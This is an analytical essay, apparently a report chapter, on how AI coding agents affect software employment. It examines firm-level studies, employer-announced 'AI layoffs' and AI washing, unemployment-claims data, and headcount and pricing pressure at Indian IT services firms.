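If tools make review much faster, today's firms will be a poor guide to later ones. In Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as quickly as coding.

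### What the employment estimates rule out

Chen and Stratton measured a firm's total employment by the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, and its engineering employment by the number of active workers on Jellyfish. Neither changed significantly after firms adopted agents. The estimates in the August version rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment, but engineering employment could have fallen by as much as 13.8 percent.

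At a firm with 1,000 employees, 200 of them engineers, the estimates are compatible with a loss of up to 29 jobs overall or up to 27 engineering jobs. The study therefore does not rule out an effect on jobs, but its central estimates are close to zero, and small effects fit the data better than large ones.

The limit on total employment is more informative for companies made up largely of engineers. If 500 of the 1,000 employees were engineers and agents affected nobody else, a loss of 29 jobs would be under 6 percent of the engineers. But a firm that also hired more salespeople could lose more engineers than that without its total employment falling by 2.9 percent.

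Even serious losses could fall within these limits. Crane and Soto's estimate of 3 percent slower growth a year adds up to about 9 percent over three years, which is within the 13.8 percent limit. Losses among beginners would be even harder to detect. If a tenth of a firm's engineers are under 26 and it employs 20 percent fewer of them, its engineering employment falls by only 2 percent.

Reduced hiring also takes time to affect headcount. In a July 2026 presentation of their Copilot study, Raymond and Dillon put the fall in technical hiring at 36 percent, compared with 29 percent in their paper. The confidence interval ran from 3 to 65 percent. They found that a scheduled contract review lowered the logarithm of hiring by 0.087 and raised the share of firms using Copilot by 19.3 percentage points. Only the firms that adopted Copilot because of the review can have produced the fall in hiring,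 so its size at those firms is

−0.087 / 0.193 ≈ −0.45

On a logarithmic scale, −0.45 is a fall of about 36 percent.

The average company in that study had about 8,300 employees. About 12 percent of the workforce was technical, which suggests roughly 1,000 technical workers per company. The paper's estimate of about 16 fewer hires a quarter amounts to about 64 a year. If departures did not change, technical employment would be about 6 percent lower after a year than it would have been without Copilot. Chen and Stratton could have missed a loss of that size in their estimate for engineers.

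In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), managers at 58 companies that use its Claude models reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. This fits Raymond and Dillon's results, but Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees its products, and interviews cannot establish how many people these companies would have hired without AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard found a much more precise null result in Denmark, though for chatbots rather than agents. In a 2025 working paper, they linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, to government employment records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Workers reported saving about 3 percent of their time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week.

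Their more recent finding on young Danes is also evidence against a large effect of chatbots. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents came into wide use.

### Productivity gains and changes in tasks

AI can make a whole firm more productive, so that it expands and needs more staff of every kind. It can also take over some workers' tasks while giving others more to do. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, built a model that separates these effects. In simplified form:

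change in demand for a group of workers = firm-wide productivity effect + effect of changes in that group's tasks

Suppose a firm has 40 junior and 60 senior workers, and higher productivity raises its demand for both groups by 5 percent. AI also takes over enough junior tasks to reduce demand for juniors by 5 percent, and creates enough senior work to raise demand for seniors by another 3 percent. The firm still employs 40 juniors but now has about 65 seniors. Juniors' share of the workforce has fallen from 40 to 38 percent, although no junior has lost a job. Without the change in tasks, however, the firm would have hired two more juniors.

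Chandar and Klein Teeselink applied the model to 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as an AI adopter if it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI, and compared adopters' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. Studying foreign affiliates helps because a parent company's decision to adopt AI is less likely to depend on business conditions at a particular affiliate.

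The junior share of employment fell at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because senior employment grew rather than because junior employment shrank. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also found tentative evidence that productivity and total employment grew modestly. These results are more favourable than those of the American research on adopting firms, which found a sharp relative fall in junior employment. But they cover all kinds of workers, and software developers may have fared differently. A job advertisement that mentions generative AI is also weak evidence of adoption, since the job may involve no more than using a chatbot.

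Job advertisements suggest that agents reduce demand for juniors more than for seniors. Borri and colleagues found that, in the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, advertisements for non-senior jobs grew 4.54 percent less for each standard deviation of exposure to agents. They found no significant effect on advertisements for senior jobs. Advertisements for jobs that required the use of AI tools were hardly affected, while those for other jobs grew 5.23 percent less. In a related analysis by industry, the largest estimate was for health companies, so these figures cover more than programming jobs.

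Workers can also move to tasks that AI does less well. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) studied earlier forms of AI between 2010 and 2023 and found that demand fell for the tasks most exposed to them. According to Borri and colleagues' summary of this research, shifts to other tasks and growth at the adopting firms offset much of the effect on employment. Software engineers could move to code review, at least if they are experienced enough to do it.

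### Job losses that these comparisons can miss

Growing firms may adopt AI sooner, which would hide job losses. Raymond and Dillon used contract dates to avoid this problem, but Chen and Stratton had no such outside source of variation and relied on when firms adopted the tools. The bias could also run the other way. A company short of money might buy agents to save on staff, and Chen and Stratton would then attribute to the agents cuts that the company would have made anyway.

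Engineers may also use agents before their employer officially adopts them, or use tools that Jellyfish does not track. Employment at the comparison firms would then already reflect some of the effect. If full use of agents reduces engineering employment by 6 percent, and unofficial use has already reduced it by 3 percent at the comparison firms, the study would show a loss of only about 3 percent.

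An adopter may also take business from its competitors. Suppose two rival firms each have 100 engineers. One adopts an agent, wins customers from the other and keeps all its engineers, while the other shrinks to 90. If the second firm serves as the comparison group, the estimated effect is

(100 − 100) − (90 − 100) = +10

The agent appears to have created ten jobs, although the two firms together have lost ten.

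Contractors' jobs are missing from these estimates too, because a firm that stops using freelancers does not reduce its own headcount. Similarly, a bank that uses agents for maintenance work it once sent to an IT services company may keep all its own engineers, while the contractor loses the work. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that firms were using AI in place of freelancers hired online, at a cost 20 to 25 times lower. It cautions that total demand for labour could still rise, for example because companies need people to deploy and maintain AI systems.

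## Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Comparisons between companies show little sign that AI coding tools lead to layoffs. But many employers say they have laid people off because of AI, and newspapers report the combined total as "AI layoffs". These totals are based on the reasons employers give, which may not be their actual reasons.

### How the tallies are made

The most quoted source is the monthly report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which began tracking AI as a reason for job cuts in 2023 and counts cuts when employers announce them. The exchange operator CME Group warns that the report does not distinguish planned near-term cuts from long-term ones. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the reasons are the ones employers give. The count is therefore not an independent measure of what drove each cut.

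The often-quoted figure of 112,000 job cuts attributed to AI covers January to July 2026. By the end of November, the total had reached 142,393, compared with 54,694 at the same point in 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The figures below for August to October were calculated by subtracting the other months from the total.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
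|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 23.6% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6.2% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled in a year, partly because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. In 2025, the US government's DOGE cost-cutting drive accounted for 293,753 cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been 12 percent.

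The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI also doesn't closely follow how much the tools are used. Programmers used agents more in the autumn of 2026 than in the spring, yet employers attributed fewer than 9,000 cuts to AI from August to October. A few large announcements can account for most of a month's total.

The 178,450 job cuts at technology companies in 2026 include cuts made for reasons other than AI. In November, technology companies announced 6,949 cuts in total, while employers in all industries attributed 20,992 cuts to AI. At least 14,043 of those AI cuts, about two thirds, were therefore outside the technology industry.

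*List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), a regularly updated list on Programs.com, counts 150,606 AI-related cuts in 2025, nearly three times Challenger's 54,836. It includes cuts outside the United States, some of them at IT services companies, and counts cuts planned over several years in the year they were announced. Some entries are also doubtful. The list includes 1,700 cuts at ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, but the entry's only reference to AI is that the AI boom brought ASML record orders, and the remark it quotes from ASML's finance chief doesn't mention AI.

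Even if every employer were honest, counting the reasons they give for layoffs would not measure how many job losses AI caused. Suppose a company's sales fall and it has to cut 500 jobs. It chooses programmers because it has just bought a coding agent, and it tells investors about the agent. Without AI, it would still have cut 500 jobs, but in other departments. The count would still include all 500 as jobs lost to AI.

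The tally also leaves out unannounced cuts and hiring that employers decided against, so it can understate the total number of jobs lost to AI even if it overstates the number of dismissals AI has caused.

### Block, Snap, Intuit and Procter & Gamble

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write about the limits of AI, examine three layoffs from 2026 in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They argue against the idea of AI-driven mass layoffs, so they may have chosen facts that support their case.

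**Block**, the company behind the payment apps Square and Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI was "enabling a new way of working" with "smaller and flatter teams", and pointed to improvements in AI models in late 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Block was under heavy financial pressure after more than tripling its staff during the pandemic. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team who turned down a 75 percent raise and left, wrote that Block had laid off 40 percent of its workforce and that AI had brought "very limited gains in productivity".

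Block may mostly have been reversing its expansion, since a company that grows from 100 employees to 300 and then dismisses 40 percent of them still has 180. But over-hiring does not explain why it waited until 2026. The new models may have given Dorsey the confidence to make a cut that was already overdue. One data scientist's experience is not enough to show how much work AI was doing across the company. A breakdown of the 4,000 jobs by role would be better evidence.

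Snap, the company behind Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI, which he said generated 65 percent of the company's new code. Snap has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and its shares had fallen over 30 percent in 2026. An activist investor had also been campaigning for it to cut costs.

About 150 of the jobs were in Snap's augmented reality division and covered various roles. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI were the reason, the cuts would have fallen on programmers and other workers exposed to AI throughout the company. That is a good argument about those 150 jobs, but they are only 15 percent of the total. Spiegel's figure for code does not show that AI was doing the work of the other 850 people, since Chen and Stratton found that companies can produce much more code while finishing little more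 work. The investor's campaign is a good explanation for the timing of the cuts, but AI may still have influenced how many people Spiegel thought the company could do without.

**Intuit**, which makes the tax software TurboTax, announced about 3,000 job cuts in May, alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists linked the cuts to the deals, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI". The company was cutting jobs that mainly involved coordination and removing excess layers of management. Intuit is profitable, so it had less need than Snap to save money quickly.

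Block and Intuit both wanted flatter organisations, but Block attributed its layoffs to AI, while Intuit denied that AI had played any part. Intuit's denial is no easier to check than Block's claim. However, Intuit could have cited AI, an explanation that many managers think their audiences prefer, so its denial is somewhat more believable.

One of the largest cases of the autumn came from outside software. In November, Procter & Gamble, a solidly profitable consumer-goods company, said it planned to cut the workforce that makes and ships its goods by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. 中财网 reports that it intends to do this through automation. The plan is poor evidence that AI already does the work, because automating a factory or warehouse can involve robots and conveyor systems as well as AI, and the company has given itself about four years.

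The plan probably had a large effect on November's tally. According to Blumenfeld, consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380. If Procter & Gamble accounts for most of these cuts, it may also account for most of the 20,992 that employers attributed to AI. That total would then mostly be jobs that people still hold and may keep for years.

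According to *AI revolution comes at a human cost* (Sandle, 2026), the German software company SAP was reportedly considering 10,000 job cuts in November, but this does not show that any jobs were lost. Sandle also reports research that links almost half of technology job cuts in 2026 to "AI adoption and investment", a phrase that covers both companies that replace staff with AI and companies that cut staff to pay for it.

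### The case for AI washing

Narayanan and Kapoor call the Block, Snap and Intuit stories "classic 'AI washing'" and say that every story they examined about AI layoffs in software followed the same pattern. The label does not fit Intuit well, because the press attributed its layoffs to AI and the company rejected that explanation.

In a survey published by the website Resume Templates, 59 percent of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better to stakeholders than financial trouble. This is good evidence that employers exaggerate AI's role, but it doesn't show that AI played no part. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, has asked companies preparing AI layoffs whether they have a mature AI application ready to take over the jobs, and says that nine times out of ten they do not.

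Companies planning mass layoffs in New York must notify the state under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and the state asks employers who tick it to name the technology, according to National Law Review.

More than 160 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). By late May 2026 only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it, the state's labour department told Narayanan and Kapoor. Its notice covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in that period, or about 0.2 percent. If AI's share had matched the 4.7 percent in Challenger's national count for most of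 2025, nearly 1,200 workers would have been covered.

When Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025, a senior vice president cited advances in AI as one reason it could operate with fewer people, Duarte notes. Yet Amazon did not tick the box for automation on its New York layoff filings, though these may have covered different jobs.

According to National Law Review, the empty boxes could mean either that AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or that it is and businesses are not reporting it. Employers may please investors by saying that AI has made them more efficient, but they have no similar incentive to tell a state agency that AI has replaced workers. Such an admission can also damage a company's reputation, as Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points out. The question on the form is also vague. Michael Goldfarb, an employment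 lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state makes clear what counts and whether employers have to answer.

Public announcements therefore probably overstate AI's role in layoffs, while the New York forms probably understate it. The two sources suggest that AI's share of layoffs is between 0.2 and 21 percent, a range too wide to be of much use.

More states are requiring employers to disclose layoffs related to AI. Connecticut began in October 2026. California will do so from July 2027 and will publish quarterly totals, according to Giella. But California's law leaves existing penalties unchanged, as the law firm Littler notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, and employers will still decide for themselves whether AI was the cause. A bill in Congress would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Representative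 Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, says it would also provide data on changes in hiring. Hiring data would be more useful than layoff data for software, where the best evidence points to reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

### Unemployment claims in California

Researchers can use unemployment claims to study job losses without relying on employers' explanations. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses the occupations that claimants select when they apply. It scores each occupation's exposure in two ways, by what AI could do and by how often people use Claude. Software developers and customer service representatives are both in the most exposed group.

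California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) found no statewide surge up to May 2026 in unemployment claims from workers exposed to AI. By one measure of exposure, highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–2019, but the increase was not statistically significant. Claims did not jump in the autumn of 2026 either. They averaged about 49,800 a month in October, slightly fewer than in September.

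This is good evidence against mass layoffs, but it could easily miss losses on the scale of Challenger's count. About 20 percent of all job cuts announced in 2026 were in California. If the same was true of cuts attributed to AI, the state had about 2,600 a month. Hyman and colleagues estimate that 58 percent of the people affected by a group of announced AI layoffs claimed benefits within ten weeks. Applying that rate gives

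2,600 × 0.58 ≈ 1,500 claims a month

or about 3 percent of claims from highly exposed workers. The monthly totals often vary by 1 to 4 percent anyway. Even if AI had truly caused every cut in Challenger's count, the statewide figures might not show it.

The results for graduates are more worrying. Claims by people with a bachelor's degree from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They then fell to about 16,000 by May 2026, still almost a quarter above the November 2022 level. Claims by graduates from the least exposed occupations rose less. Highly exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in professional services, the sector that includes many software developers, also made more claims.

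AI does not explain the 2023 peak well, because coding agents were not yet widely used and technology companies were laying off staff hired during the pandemic. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claimants' jobs to AI began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues agree that the first increase probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic, but they think the continued high level of claims into 2026 is harder to explain without AI.

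Weak hiring could also explain the higher claims. Many people who lose a job find another without claiming benefits. If 1,000 graduates are laid off each month and 600 find work quickly, 400 may claim. If jobs become scarce and only 450 find work quickly, 550 may claim, even though layoffs have not increased. The higher claims therefore suggest that exposed graduates had more trouble finding work after losing a job, but not necessarily that more of them lost one.

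The data also provide little information about the youngest workers. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate increase in claims among them, but many have not worked long enough to qualify for benefits, and graduates who have never had a job cannot claim them.

To test their data, the researchers looked at six large employers that had publicly announced AI-driven layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Claims from their former staff had been steady at about 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially among workers in highly exposed occupations. This confirms that the data can be used to detect a mass layoff, but not that AI caused these layoffs, because the researchers chose the employers partly because they had cited AI. Claims would also jump if a company had hired too many programmers and blamed AI when it dismissed them.

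### Cutting jobs before AI can do the work

Cuts made in anticipation of AI appear to be common. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey of executives for *Harvard Business Review*, 21 percent said they had made large cuts of this kind, and another 39 percent had made small or moderate ones. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

The fair comparison is between 21 and 2 percent, since both figures refer to large reductions. But they are hard to reconcile with the survey by Davis, Foster and colleagues, in which most firms reported that AI had no effect on employment. The surveys had different respondents and questions, but such a large disagreement is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figures.

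Narayanan and Kapoor present the survey as evidence of AI washing, but an executive who sincerely expects AI to do the work is not AI washing, even if the expectation turns out to be wrong. They also cite Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box. He argues that chief executives overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype with it and do not see the other 90 percent of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor say Dorsey's statements fit this pattern. If so, Dorsey believed what he said, and Block's layoffs were at least partly anticipatory cuts rather than AI washing.

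The difference matters when deciding whether AI caused the loss. In AI washing, the employer would have cut the job anyway, so AI did not cause the loss. In a true anticipatory cut, the employer would have kept the job if nobody had expected AI to take it over. One could object that the cause is then a belief about AI rather than AI itself. If a shop dismissed staff because of a false rumour that a rival was about to open next door, few people would say the rival had taken their jobs.

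But managers' beliefs about AI have more basis than a false rumour, because they come partly from using the tools and watching them improve. When employers cut jobs because they genuinely expect AI to do the work later, it is reasonable to count those cuts as present job losses that AI helped to cause. They should not count as displacement, though, because AI is not yet doing the work.

Suppose a company lays off 50 programmers because it expects coding agents to replace them. A year later, the agents can do the work of only 20, so the company hires 30 people. The net loss has fallen from the 50 jobs cut in expectation of AI to the 20 that agents replaced. A tally of announced layoffs would still show 50, because it doesn't subtract later hiring.

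The expectation that agents will replace programmers can also be partly self-fulfilling. Once the programmers have gone, managers have a strong reason to reorganise the remaining work around the agents, and they may find that they don't need to rehire.

There is little evidence of rehiring. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that reversed course on AI in 2025 after using it in place of customer service staff. Customer service is different work from programming, and one case is not enough to establish how common such reversals are. Employers also have little reason to publicise them. A software company that dismissed too many programmers could refill the posts a few at a time, or in a country with lower wages, without announcing that it had been wrong.

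## Employment at IT services companies

India's five largest IT services companies grew by 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). They grew even though clients were using AI to argue for lower prices. But new graduates account for the increase. At two of the five, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and HCLTech, the number of employees who were not new graduates fell by about 14,500.

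### Headcount and revenue

| Company | Employees, September 2026 | Change since June 2026 | Change over the year | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Revenue growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | +4,258 | +0.8% | $7.7 billion | 2.8% |
| Infosys | 332,542 | +4,480 | +0.2% | $5.1 billion | 1.5% |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | +6,450 | +1.6% | $3.8 billion | 2.6% |
| Wipro | — | −6,716 | — | $2.6 billion | 0.6% |
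| Tech Mahindra | — | +1,928 | — | $1.7 billion | 7.2% |

The growth rates are from *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026), which collected them from company results. They are in constant currency, which excludes changes in exchange rates. TCS's revenue, for example, grew by 11 percent in rupees but by only 2.8 percent in constant currency. The dollar revenues of TCS, HCLTech and Tech Mahindra in the table were converted at about 94.5 rupees to the dollar, the rate implied by Wipro's results in *Wipro Q2 net profit falls to Rs 3,200 crore* (Prokerala, 2026).

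HCLTech's headcount reached a record in the September quarter, and its increase was the largest in 16 quarters, according to Free Press Journal's *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter, Headcount Hits Record 2.3 Lakh* (2026). Its headcount had fallen by 3,292 in the previous quarter. EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) reports that Infosys had only 551 more employees than a year earlier. TCS accounted for 13,537 of the 16,055 employees that the five companies added in six months.

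Over a longer period, employment at these companies has barely grown. IANS's *Top IT firms’ hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* reports that the five added 12,718 people in the year to March 2025 and lost 7,389 the next year, though Policy Circle's *IT hiring slowdown signals structural reset* puts the loss at 6,981. Including the latest six months, they gained about 21,000 people in two and a half years, less than 2 percent of their workforce.

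Wipro began to shrink before coding agents existed. Its headcount had fallen by about 7 percent to 244,707 in September 2023, when clients were slow to replace projects that were ending, according to Outlook Business' *Wipro Q2 Net Profit Almost Flat At Rs 2,667 Crore*. Two years later it was about 235,000, according to SightsIn Plus' *Wipro Q2 FY26 hiring expands as attrition falls*. Wipro lost 6,716 people in the summer of 2026, a much faster decline, but its revenue was flat, so weak demand could explain at least part of the loss.

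### TCS's cuts and later hiring

In July 2025 TCS announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 percent of its workforce. By the end of September, its headcount had fallen by 19,755, from 613,069 to 593,314, according to Republic World's *TCS Reports Sharp Headcount Drop of Nearly 20,000 in Q2 FY26*. The Week's *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins* (2025) reports that TCS recorded 11.35 billion rupees, about $129 million, in severance costs for mid-level and senior employees that quarter.

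Some of the fall in TCS's headcount could have come from employees who resigned and were not replaced, although Business Standard describes all of it as layoffs. TCS's attrition rate, which mostly measures resignations, was 13.3 percent a year, or about 20,000 people a quarter. If the company dismissed 12,000 people and did not replace 8,000 who resigned, its headcount would have fallen by about as much as it did.

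Headcount kept falling, to about 582,000 in December 2025. TCS then added 2,356 people in the first quarter of 2026 and 9,279 in the second, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Adds 9,279 Employees In Q1, Highest Quarterly Hiring* (2026). It added another 4,258 in the third quarter, so it has regained about half of the 31,000 jobs it lost in the second half of 2025.

These cuts do not look like a case of agents replacing programmers. People Matters cites a report that more than 12,000 of those who left were middle and senior managers. On its July 2026 earnings call, TCS listed "pyramid optimization" among its ways of controlling costs (*Transcript for Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). In IT services this usually means employing more juniors for each senior person because juniors cost less, which a company can do without AI. AI may still have contributed indirectly, if clients' demands for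 cheaper contracts made TCS look for savings.

### Changes that headcount hides

These companies can shrink by not replacing employees who resign. Infosys reports an attrition rate of 12.7 percent for its IT services business. At that rate, a company of its size loses about 42,000 people a year, so leaving one in ten of those jobs unfilled would reduce its headcount by about 4,200.

The mix of staff can also change while the total rises. TCS took on about 24,000 graduates between April and September, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, and HCLTech took on 7,192. Subtracting the graduates from the net change gives the change in everyone else:

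- TCS: 13,537 − 24,000 ≈ −10,500
- HCLTech: 3,158 − 7,192 ≈ −4,000

That is a fall of about 1.8 percent at each company in six months. The true fall is slightly smaller if some of the new graduates have already left. UnearthInsight, a research firm, estimates that the five companies together added only 12,000 to 13,000 graduates, but that is hard to reconcile with TCS's own figure.

Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that Indian IT companies were laying off more workers with five to twelve years' experience than they were replacing, especially in application maintenance, manual testing and technical support. Sharma says AI is reducing the need for routine work in these roles. In American payroll data, by contrast, the youngest software workers have fared worst. An Indian graduate costs much less than someone with ten years' experience, so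 a company under pressure to lower its prices may prefer to keep hiring graduates.

Even so, Indian graduates may not be doing well. TCS plans to hire 25,000 in the year to March 2027, which Policy Circle considers well below earlier levels, and Wipro had hired only 1,000 from campuses by October. Seasonal timing also makes the latest figures look better. Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs says in Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) that most campus recruits start work between July and December, so a large increase in those months is not a sign of recovering demand.

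Some employees are on the "bench", meaning they have no client project. TCS's finance chief, Samir Seksaria, said in October that the company had "invested in a higher bench" and was also using more subcontractors. A larger bench makes headcount overstate how much work the company has. Using more subcontractors makes headcount understate it, because they work on the company's projects but are not on its payroll.

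People Matters reports that acquisitions accounted for most of the small headcount gains at the five companies between April and December 2025, and that several would otherwise have stayed level or shrunk. Acquisitions can raise a company's headcount without creating jobs, because the employees already worked for the acquired company.

### Two figures of 3 percent

TCS's total headcount rose by 2.7 percent between December 2025 and September 2026, and HCLTech's rose by 1.7 percent. Data from Xpheno, an Indian staffing firm, seem to contradict this rise. Xpheno found that headcount at leading technology companies, including TCS, fell by 3 percent in 2026, according to an October report in the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Given the companies' own totals, the 3 percent fall cannot describe the whole workforces of TCS and HCLTech.

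Xpheno's figure covers staff in IT and engineering roles, while the companies count everyone they employ, including trainees and office staff. If Xpheno's data miss recent graduates, perhaps because they are still in training, both sets of figures could be right. TCS and HCLTech each lost nearly 2 percent of their other staff in six months. Infosys's figures are harder to reconcile with Xpheno's, because Infosys reports its software professionals separately, and their number rose by 4,469 between June and September.

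TeamLease also quotes a figure of 3 percent, but for a fall in hiring rather than in headcount. If a company hires 97 people instead of 100 while 90 leave, its hiring falls by 3 percent but its workforce still grows by seven.

Openings for technology workers in India were at a 28-month low in June 2026, after falling 14 percent in one month, according to The Week's *India's active tech talent demand hits 28-month low in June* (2026). The article attributes this mainly to the American market and uncertainty over US work visas. TCS still added over 9,000 people that quarter, but most were probably graduates it had made offers to months earlier.

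### Lower prices for the same work

Clients are using AI to negotiate lower prices, as the companies openly acknowledge. HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, said in the spring of 2026 that a contract once worth $100 million would now bring in roughly $80 million. Kashish's *Has AI broken the Indian IT model*, a review of earnings calls published by the brokerage Zerodha, collects this and similar remarks. TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, told analysts in July that the company typically passes on productivity gains of 10 to 15 percent when a contract comes up for renewal. Infosys's finance chief, Jayesh Sanghrajka, expected clients to receive most of the gains on existing work.

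Suppose a client pays a company $10 million a year to maintain its software. The company assigns 200 engineers, who cost $35,000 each. At renewal, the client demands a 20 percent price cut. The effect on the engineers depends on how much labour the agents actually save. The table excludes the cost of the agents.

| | Old contract | New contract, agents save 20% of labour | New contract, agents save 10% of labour |
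|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Engineers needed | 200 | 160 | 180 |
| Cost of engineers | $7 million | $5.6 million | $6.3 million |
| Left for other costs and profit | $3 million (30%) | $2.4 million (30%) | $1.7 million (21%) |
| Revenue per engineer | $50,000 | $50,000 | $44,400 |

If the agents save 20 percent of the labour, the company can keep its margin by moving 40 engineers off the contract. To keep those engineers employed at the new price, it has to find another $2 million of work, equal to a quarter of the renewed contract's value. Vijayakumar likewise says that selling the same total value of contracts takes 25 to 30 percent more effort.

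If the agents save only 10 percent, the savings will not cover the discount the company has promised. It could accept a lower profit, or it could reduce the average cost of its 180 engineers to about $31,100 by replacing experienced people with graduates. In the second case, experienced staff would lose their jobs because of the client's expectations of AI, even though graduates would be doing their work.

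HCLTech's Vijayakumar estimates that AI could disrupt 40 percent of the industry's work, and that revenue from this work could shrink by 3 to 5 percent a year. HCLTech estimates that this would reduce its total revenue by 2 to 3 percent a year, before any new business. TCS's figures suggest a similar loss. If contracts lasted five years and a fifth of them came up for renewal each year, discounts of 10 to 15 percent would also reduce revenue by 2 to 3 percent a year.

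If staff numbers fell in proportion, HCLTech would need about 4,600 to 6,900 fewer people each year. At its current attrition rate of 12.8 percent, about 29,000 people leave each year, so it could make the whole reduction without layoffs. So far it has won enough other work to keep growing. It told investors in October that it could "very effectively offset the AI-related deflation". Krithivasan similarly said clients who receive savings often give TCS more work.

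The best evidence that automation has already displaced people comes from an HCLTech earnings call in mid-2025. Vijayakumar said the company had "a good amount of people released due to the productivity improvements". He said some were hard to move to other projects because automation was now meeting some of the demand for entry-level and lower-end skills. "Released" probably means that they came off a project, not that they were all dismissed. He gave no number and spoke of automation in general, which includes tools older than coding agents.

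Prices have also fallen for reasons other than AI. Krithivasan said that clients were postponing projects because of geopolitical uncertainty, and Sanghrajka said that competition had intensified. When work is scarce, suppliers have to offer discounts to win it. Clients can cite AI to justify a discount they would have demanded anyway, much as employers can cite it to justify layoffs.

### Contracts that pay for results

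In the example above, if an agent let the supplier cut the team from 200 engineers to 160 in the middle of a fixed-price contract, the amount left over would rise from $3 million to $4.4 million a year until renewal. Fixed-price contracts protect a supplier's revenue from AI, but they also give the supplier a stronger reason than hourly billing does to use fewer people.

IT services companies are moving towards charging for finished work, though at different speeds. Cognizant already earns more than half of its revenue from fixed-price and per-transaction work. Mohit Joshi, head of Tech Mahindra, has proposed charging for "service tokens", units of finished work such as one step in processing a supplier's invoice. The client would pay for the step whether a person or an AI agent did it. According to Dhruvaraj, Tech Mahindra also says it is using more AI to reduce the labour needed for its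 fixed-price and outcome-based projects. On its April 2026 earnings call, Wipro (2026) said clients' spending decisions were increasingly tied to outcomes. Sanghrajka of Infosys was more cautious in mid-2025 and did not expect the whole pricing model to change within about a year.

### Work that clients take in-house

Foreign companies increasingly employ their own engineers in India, in offices called global capability centres. If a bank moves a project from TCS to its own office in Bengaluru, TCS loses the work but India may not lose any jobs.

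The Indian industry as a whole added 135,000 people in 2026, mostly at these centres, and now employs 5.9 million, according to figures from the industry association Nasscom, quoted second-hand by Multibagg AI. The centres' growth suggests that India has lost less software work, if any, than the weak headcount at the five big contractors implies. TCS has set up a unit that helps clients build and run such centres.

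There is much less evidence that agents are causing this shift. In theory they could, because a small in-house team with agents might maintain software that once needed a large contractor. But the centres were already in their third straight year of expansion, so the trend began before companies widely used agents. The centres also let a company hire Indian engineers without paying a contractor's profit margin, which would be attractive even without AI.

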